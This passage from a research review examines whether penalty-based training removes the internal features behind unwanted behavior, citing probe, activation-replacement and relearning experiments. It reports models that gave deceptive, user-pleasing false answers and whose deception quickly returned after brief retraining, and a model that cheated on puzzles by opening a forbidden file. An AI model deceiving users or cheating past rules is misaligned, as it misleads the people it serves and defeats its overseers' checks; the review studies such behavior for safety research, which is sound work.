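To find where the model chooses its move, Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. While the model processed one board, they replaced its activations at the answer position with those from the other board. At layer 25, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without replacement and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Pushing the activations along the middle-layer direction that represents whose turn it is didn't change the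 move either. The most visibly reorganized features therefore did not directly determine the answer at that position.

This study tests decodability and, through the replacements, causal use. It provides less evidence about suppression because most of the concepts describe the board in the prompt, so they are more like trigger features than plans. A closer test would look for the plan to make a particular bad move before and after training made that move rare. Here too, GRPO rewarded good moves and penalized bad ones in the same run.

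Nagar and Tan found the clearest changes in the middle layers, whereas Du and colleagues found them near the output. Both used Qwen2.5 models of about the same size and read the activations at the end of the prompt, but their results may differ because they measured different things. If training shifts the activations for every prompt by the same amount, a feature's average activation changes but the separation between prompts doesn't. Training can also move the prompts' activations relative to one another without changing the averages. The tasks also differed, and neither result shows which layers' weights caused the changes.

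### Training against deception

Two studies tested suppression more directly. Tang and Khanna examined the internals of context-blind versions of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, each trained on the responses the original model gave without pressure to please the user. On new questions, this training had lowered deceptive answers from 66.6% to 0.7% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in the DeepSeek model.

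Probes at every eighth layer distinguished prompts with the pressure from prompts without it. Their accuracy was 0.99 before training and 0.93 to 0.99 after, so the pressure remained decodable. This is expected, since the pressure was still in the prompt.

At layer 8, the direction that separated the two kinds of prompt was nearly the same after training as before, with cosine similarities of 0.88 and 0.95. At layer 56, the pressured prompts' average position along the original direction changed sign, from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in the DeepSeek model. The early layers thus continued to represent the pressure in much the same way, while training had added a large opposing shift in later layers. This resembles the two-weight example, in which a feature reverses its sign and stays decodable. Whether a probe fitted before training would now misclassify prompts also depends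 on where the neutral prompts moved.

The probe for the behavior itself had an AUC of at most 0.68 for the original QwQ and 0.58 for the original DeepSeek model, so it was too weak to settle whether a plan feature survived.

Relearning tests showed that deception could return quickly. Tang and Khanna used a simple text matcher to flag answers that repeated the user's false claim. After ten training steps on deceptive examples, one example per step, the share of flagged answers rose from 1.1% to 65.2% in QwQ and from 4.9% to 82.5% in the DeepSeek model. Deceptive examples from questions the models had never trained on raised the share about as much. One hundred steps on honest answers barely changed it, so additional training alone was not enough to bring the deception back.

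The same ten examples also made the original models give false answers to 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered honestly. Much of the return in QwQ could therefore be new learning. The larger gap in the DeepSeek model is better evidence that something from the old behavior remained.

The speed of relearning also depended on which weights were trained. Tang and Khanna had trained with LoRA, and relearning normally continued from the same small set of added weights. When they first merged those weights into QwQ's and then trained a new set, ten examples left the rate at 2.2% and 3.3% in two attempts, while 25 examples raised it to 88.3%. Merging does not change what the network computes, so the features were identical at the start of both tests. A difference of a few steps is therefore poor evidence about whether a feature survived.

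### Adding a penalty to the same training

The results so far don't separate the effect of a penalty from that of a positive target. A comparison within the deception study comes closer. Tang and Khanna trained one version of each model only on target responses, and another on the same data with an added penalty on the deceptive response. The probe results and the positions along the original direction followed the same pattern in both versions, but the relearning results were very different. The table shows the percentage of answers flagged before relearning and after training on deceptive examples from new questions.

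| Model | Training | Before relearning | After 10 examples | After 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Target responses only | 2.2 | 75.8 | 79.5 |
| QwQ | Target responses and penalty | 3.7 | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek | Target responses only | 8.7 | 82.5 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | Target responses and penalty | 6.8 | 7.8 | 49.5 |

Adding the penalty made the behavior much slower to return, although the trigger remained just as decodable. The penalty may have made the deceptive responses far less likely than was necessary to stop the model from producing them. Making them likely again would then take more steps, even if all the features were intact. The protection was limited, which fits this explanation. When Tang and Khanna tripled the learning rate of the relearning steps, ten examples from the original training data raised the behavior's rate to 84.2% in QwQ and 54.4% in the DeepSeek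 model.

The penalty on false answers also made the models less able to follow a legitimate request to withhold information, which may use some of the same features as answering falsely. When the system prompt asked them to keep 30 secrets, the models trained on this data kept 20 and 5 without the penalty, and 2 and 0 with it.

This comparison isolates the effect of adding a penalty to positive training, which may differ from the effect of penalties alone. Tang and Khanna also trained models with negative preference optimization (NPO), which penalizes the deceptive response directly, alongside ordinary training on honest answers to neutral prompts. In the DeepSeek model, 25.0% of answers remained deceptive. In QwQ, the rate fell to 2.5%, but 20 of the 25 flagged answers they checked kept the flattering tone and dropped only the false claim. They ran the probes and relearning tests on the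 models trained on target responses, so the effect of NPO on the features is unclear.

### Forgotten classes in image classifiers

The clearest measurements of a negative gradient come from image classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, studied classifiers that had to forget one or more classes, such as airplanes. Like a language model, an image classifier ends by passing a hidden state through an output head and a softmax, but it chooses among tens or hundreds of classes instead of a large vocabulary.

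Gao and colleagues tested several unlearning methods. The closest to a penalty is NegGrad+, which lowers the probability of the correct label on images from the forgotten classes while continuing ordinary training on the others. Another method trains the network on the forgotten images with random labels. Both reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to below 1%. They then trained a linear probe on each network's last hidden state, using images from all the classes. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes, in percent.

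| Dataset and number of forgotten classes | Original | Further training on other classes only | NegGrad+ | Random labels | New network that never saw the classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 67.1 | 92.5 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 94.0 | 90.4 | 73.9 | 90.3 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 67.2 | 79.0 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 75.9 | 74.5 | 62.3 | 72.1 | 60.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 | 60.8 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 46.4 |
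| Tiny ImageNet, 20 | 66.1 | 63.8 | 54.7 | 57.8 | 30.4 |

With random labels, the probe recovered most of the original accuracy, although the network almost never recognized the forgotten classes. Gao and colleagues call this an illusion of unlearning and trace it to the output head. In a well-trained classifier, the hidden states for each class cluster around an average, and that class's row in the head points toward that average. After unlearning, only the forgotten class's row had stopped pointing toward its average.

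They also prove that this misalignment is the best solution for a negative gradient when the class averages are evenly spaced and fixed. The forgotten class's row then points directly away from its own average, and each of the other rows gains a small component toward that average. This matches the one-step gradient for the head. In an experiment that updated only the head, and so left the features unchanged, NegGrad+ lowered accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero and kept 93.1% accuracy on the others, slightly more than when it trained the whole network.

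When NegGrad+ updated every layer, however, the probe's accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class dropped from 94.0% to 67.1%, compared with 89.7% after further training on only the other classes. NegGrad+ also left the forgotten classes harder to decode than this control did in five of the six settings. If the runs were otherwise comparable, the negative gradient must have changed the features, even though changing the head would have been enough. The preserved features that Gao and colleagues emphasize are therefore much more typical of random labels than of NegGrad+, the method closest to a penalty.

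The last column shows that a high probe score can be misleading. A probe on a new network that had never seen the forgotten CIFAR-10 class still recognized that class 77.4% of the time. Features learned for other animals and vehicles evidently separate the missing class fairly well, so the 67.1% for NegGrad+ is not evidence that anything specific to the class survived. On Tiny ImageNet, by contrast, with 20 forgotten classes, the probe scored 54.7% after NegGrad+ but only 30.4% on the new network, so some information from the original training probably remained in the NegGrad+ network.

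A retrained control is hard to produce for a language model, because it would require repeating the original training without the penalized behavior. Image unlearning also penalizes a fixed set of images repeatedly, whereas on-policy training penalizes an output less often as it becomes rare. The damage to features in these image classifiers may therefore overstate what a short reinforcement learning run would cause.

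### Language models trained only on penalties

None of these studies clearly isolates negative updates in a language model. The penalty-only and reward-only models of Zhu and colleagues would suit such a test because they started from the same model and trained on the same problems. Researchers could choose a mistake that the original model often makes and train a probe to predict it from the activations just before it appears. They could then compare checkpoints of the two models at which the mistake has become equally rare, since the same number of steps might suppress it by different amounts. Both models would need to process the same text, so that any difference in their activations came from their weights rather than from what each had written. Replacing each model's activations with the original model's, one layer at a time, would show at which layers this brings the mistake back.

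## Penalties that do change the features

In Gao and colleagues' image classifiers, a negative gradient made a forgotten class harder to decode. Other experiments help identify what causes such changes. Some altered the features behind one behavior, and others damaged features of every kind.

### Seven ways to forget a class

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) applied seven unlearning methods to a ResNet-18 image classifier to make it forget the airplane class of CIFAR-10. They then froze each network and trained a new linear layer on its last hidden state, using labeled images from all ten classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

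| Network | Forgotten class, network's own output | Forgotten class, probe | Other classes, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0 | 45.1 | 98.3 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 46.0 | 98.1 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6 | 49.4 | 85.2 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 54.2 | 23.9 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 70.2 | 97.4 |
| POUR-D | 0.0 | 70.2 | 96.5 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 74.7 | 97.5 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 83.4 | 98.1 |

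Four methods left the forgotten class easy to decode, and none of them simply penalizes the old label. Amnesiac trains the network on wrong labels, SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for the class, and the two POUR methods rely on a projection of the last hidden state. Boundary Shrink and UNSIR came closer to the retrained network, but they also made the other classes harder to decode. Only SCRUB lowered the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class to the retrained network's level without also making the other classes harder to decode.

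### What SCRUB optimizes

SCRUB, which Kurmanji and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps a frozen copy of the original network as a teacher and trains a second copy, the student. On the images to be forgotten, the student maximizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's output probabilities and its own. On the retained images, it minimizes the same divergence together with the ordinary classification loss. Training alternates between the two sets and ends on the retained images. Plain gradient ascent, by contrast, trains only on the images to be forgotten.

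On the forgotten images, SCRUB and gradient ascent are closely related. Suppose the teacher gives output i probability q(i) and the student gives it p(i). With free logits, a SCRUB step changes logit i by η(p(i) − q(i)), while a gradient ascent step changes it by η(p(i) − 1[i = y]), where y is the correct label. These steps are nearly the same when the teacher is almost certain of the correct label. But the student starts out matching the teacher, so SCRUB's first forgetting steps are close to zero and grow as the two networks diverge.

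The main difference from plain gradient ascent is therefore the training on retained images. NegGrad+, the penalty that Gao and colleagues tested, also includes this training. The comparison can't show whether SCRUB's teacher, alternating schedule or step sizes lowered the probe's accuracy.

SCRUB and NegGrad+ both push the network away from its old answer without giving it a new one to learn. Their error signals stay large after the old answer has become unlikely, and both use a fixed set of images. Under these conditions, features should keep moving after the visible behavior has stopped changing. Training on wrong labels gives the network a target it can reach, and it left the class easier to decode in both sets of experiments.

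SCRUB didn't reproduce the retrained network's features, though. Yong and colleagues compared networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two networks arrange a set of inputs in the same way. On forgotten images, retrained networks scored about 0.80 with one another. The original network scored 0.58 against them and the SCRUB network scored 0.52, so by this measure SCRUB moved the features away from the retrained ones. On retained images, SCRUB shifted the average features 4.6 times as far as retraining did, in a partly opposite direction. The probe still classified 98.1% of those images correctly, so features can move a long way without becoming harder to decode.

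Relearning produced a different result again. Yong and colleagues trained the networks on five images from the forgotten class and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on that class. Seven of ten retrained networks reached it, after 44 to 48 passes. SCRUB's networks needed only four or five, but their accuracy on every other class fell to zero, as would happen if they labeled almost every image an airplane. Amnesiac's networks never reached 90% in three attempts, although a probe could decode the class much better from their features than from SCRUB's. As in the two-weight example, relearning speed is a poor guide to whether a feature is decodable.

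SCRUB also failed to suppress the class in two harder settings. A larger network still recognized 67.8% of the forgotten images on CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-18 recognized 26.5% on Tiny ImageNet. SCRUB's result on CIFAR-10 therefore shows what a penalty can do to features, but it may not be typical.

### How much the probe matters

SCRUB's 46% looks like complete removal only because the retrained network scored 45%, and that baseline depends on the probe. Gao and colleagues measured 77.4% for a network that had never seen the forgotten CIFAR-10 class. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, measured 91.8%, averaged over all ten classes. Yong and colleagues trained their probe for only ten passes with a small step size, so it may have ended up far from the best direction. A stronger probe might also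 recover much more of the class from SCRUB's network.

Yong and colleagues also prove that two networks with the same outputs can have different features. Their proof takes a vector that the output head maps to zero and adds it to the hidden state of every forgotten image. The outputs stay the same, but a linear probe can detect the added vector. A ResNet-18 with ten classes and a hidden state of 512 numbers has at least 502 independent directions that the head maps to zero.

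A language model's output head usually has no null space, meaning no hidden-state directions that leave the logits unchanged, because its vocabulary is much larger than its hidden state. Two language models with the same head and identical output probabilities must therefore have identical final hidden states, with rare exceptions. Information can still remain in earlier layers, or along directions that barely affect the logits. Results from image classifiers may therefore lead us to overestimate how much of a suppressed behavior can remain in a language model's final hidden state.

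### Which weights the update can change

Habbati and colleagues asked whether forgetting depends on which weights training changes. They trained the network with random wrong labels on the images to be forgotten and trained it as usual on the rest. Before any update, the last two of the network's four blocks and the output head together received about 92% of the gradient energy from the forgotten class on CIFAR-10. They argue that this concentration explains why restricting the update to supposedly important weights did not change how decodable the class remained.

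The same parts also received about 95% of the gradient energy from the retained images, so the concentration isn't specific to forgetting. It largely reflects the size of these parts, which contain about 94% of the weights in a ResNet-18. A typical weight there therefore receives no more gradient energy than one elsewhere.

They then froze the last block and the head and trained only the remaining quarter of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, a new probe recognized 96.8% of the forgotten images, compared with 98.0% when the late layers could change. This fits the prediction for a frozen head. The experiment is weaker evidence about negative gradients because the training used wrong labels.

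Experiments on factual recall in language models gave a different result. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that could name the sport an athlete plays. The prompt contains only the athlete's name, so the model has to recall the sport. Certain feed-forward layers add the sport to the model's representation of the athlete, and later components carry it to the answer.

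Guo and colleagues trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes and compared several choices of which weights to train. One version changed only the layers that look up the sport, while others changed the components with the greatest measured effect on the output. Guo and colleagues then trained probes on unedited athletes and applied them to the edited ones to see which sport the models still represented.

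After edits to the components chosen for their effect on the output, the probes' accuracy for the old sport peaked at almost 100% in the early layers. After edits to the lookup layers, the old sport was the least decodable and the new one appeared earliest. Guo and colleagues also retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered about 20% of the old answers after lookup edits and up to 63% after the other edits.

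These edits rewarded a new answer, so they don't isolate the effect of a penalty. But they test a feature that the model produces itself, which makes it more like a plan than a trigger. The prompt doesn't state the sport, so the old sport can disappear from the activations if training changes the layers that supply it.

An ordinary penalty updates every layer and doesn't target the lookup stage. When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, the old sport stayed much more decodable in the early layers than after lookup edits. This supports the expectation that unrestricted training tends to leave earlier features in place, at least when it can change how later layers use them.

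To remove facts without a replacement, they used a loss based on log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the old answer. This loss multiplies the usual logit gradients by p/(1 − p), so the penalty is about 100 times weaker than usual when p is 0.01. Such a penalty fades even on a fixed dataset, which should limit further changes to the features once the old answer is rare.

### A penalty computed from activations

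In the cases so far, training acted on the model's outputs. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) instead computed a penalty from internal activations. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles where it could cheat by opening a forbidden file, and the penalty nearly eliminated the cheating.

Before training, a linear probe distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones with 0.98 accuracy. After training, the same probe's accuracy fell to 0.57 in one variant, barely better than guessing, and to 0.87 to 0.90 in the others. Newly trained probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every variant, so the distinction was still linearly decodable, but along a different direction.

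The probes were run on transcripts that the original model had written before the penalty. The results therefore show that the trained model still represented the difference between forbidden and permitted actions in text it was given, but not whether it still formed a plan to cheat.

### Loss of features over long training

Policy-gradient training can also reduce the number of directions that a network's features occupy. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained small networks with PPO to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They measured the rank of the last hidden layer as the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the variance in its activations. The rank declined in five of six games and seven of eight robot-control settings.

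Performance eventually collapsed in three of the games and three of the four robot tasks. Most units in the last hidden layer had become inactive, giving the same output for every input. The policy then chose among its actions almost uniformly, with the same probabilities in every state. Making more updates per batch made performance collapse sooner.

If the last hidden layer no longer distinguishes one state from another, a probe there can't decode any property of the state, including the features behind a penalized action. The penalized behavior may even return, because a nearly uniform policy sometimes chooses it.

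The inactive units resemble the predicted case in which a ReLU unit switches off on every training input and stops learning. Moalla and colleagues attribute the decline to the changing data and targets of reinforcement learning, and their experiments don't separate the effects of penalties from those of rewards. Adding a loss to limit how far the hidden layer's inputs could move between batches reduced the damage. They also found that clipping stops working near a collapse, because when states have similar features, an update for one also changes the policy in all the others. Their networks lacked the normalization layers that most language models have.

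In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter transformer, Qwen3-VL, to complete tasks on web pages. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the effective rank of a late layer fell from about nine to almost one, while earlier layers kept theirs. The model's success rate dropped from 49% to 33%. At twice that learning rate, the model failed every task, but the late layer's rank did not fall. The learning rate, rather than the length of training, determined which kind of failure occurred.

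Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares of variance along each principal direction. It can fall without any loss of information. If activations vary equally along nine directions, the effective rank is 9. If the variance along one direction alone then grows 1,000-fold, the effective rank drops to about 1.06, although a probe could still read the other eight directions. Something similar may have happened in the 8-billion-parameter version of the model. Its late-layer effective rank fell to about two, yet its most likely next token stayed the same in 78% to 95% of the tested states.

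Gan and colleagues also restored parts of the damaged 4-billion-parameter model from its original weights. On tasks of intermediate difficulty, the damaged model succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 37% before GRPO. Restoring only the attention weights raised success to 37%, and restoring only the feed-forward weights raised it to 40%. Restoring random sets of weights of the same size raised it to 19% on average. The trained weights of each type therefore still worked with the original weights of the other, so much of the original computation must have survived in both.

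The damaged models failed mainly by producing invalid output, and some could no longer do certain tasks at all, which also suggests general damage. Rank alone can't show which features were lost. A more direct test would track the accuracy of two sets of probes during the same training run, one for the penalized behavior and one for unrelated properties that were equally easy to decode at the start. If training removed the penalized behavior's features in particular, the first set's accuracy would fall more than the second's.
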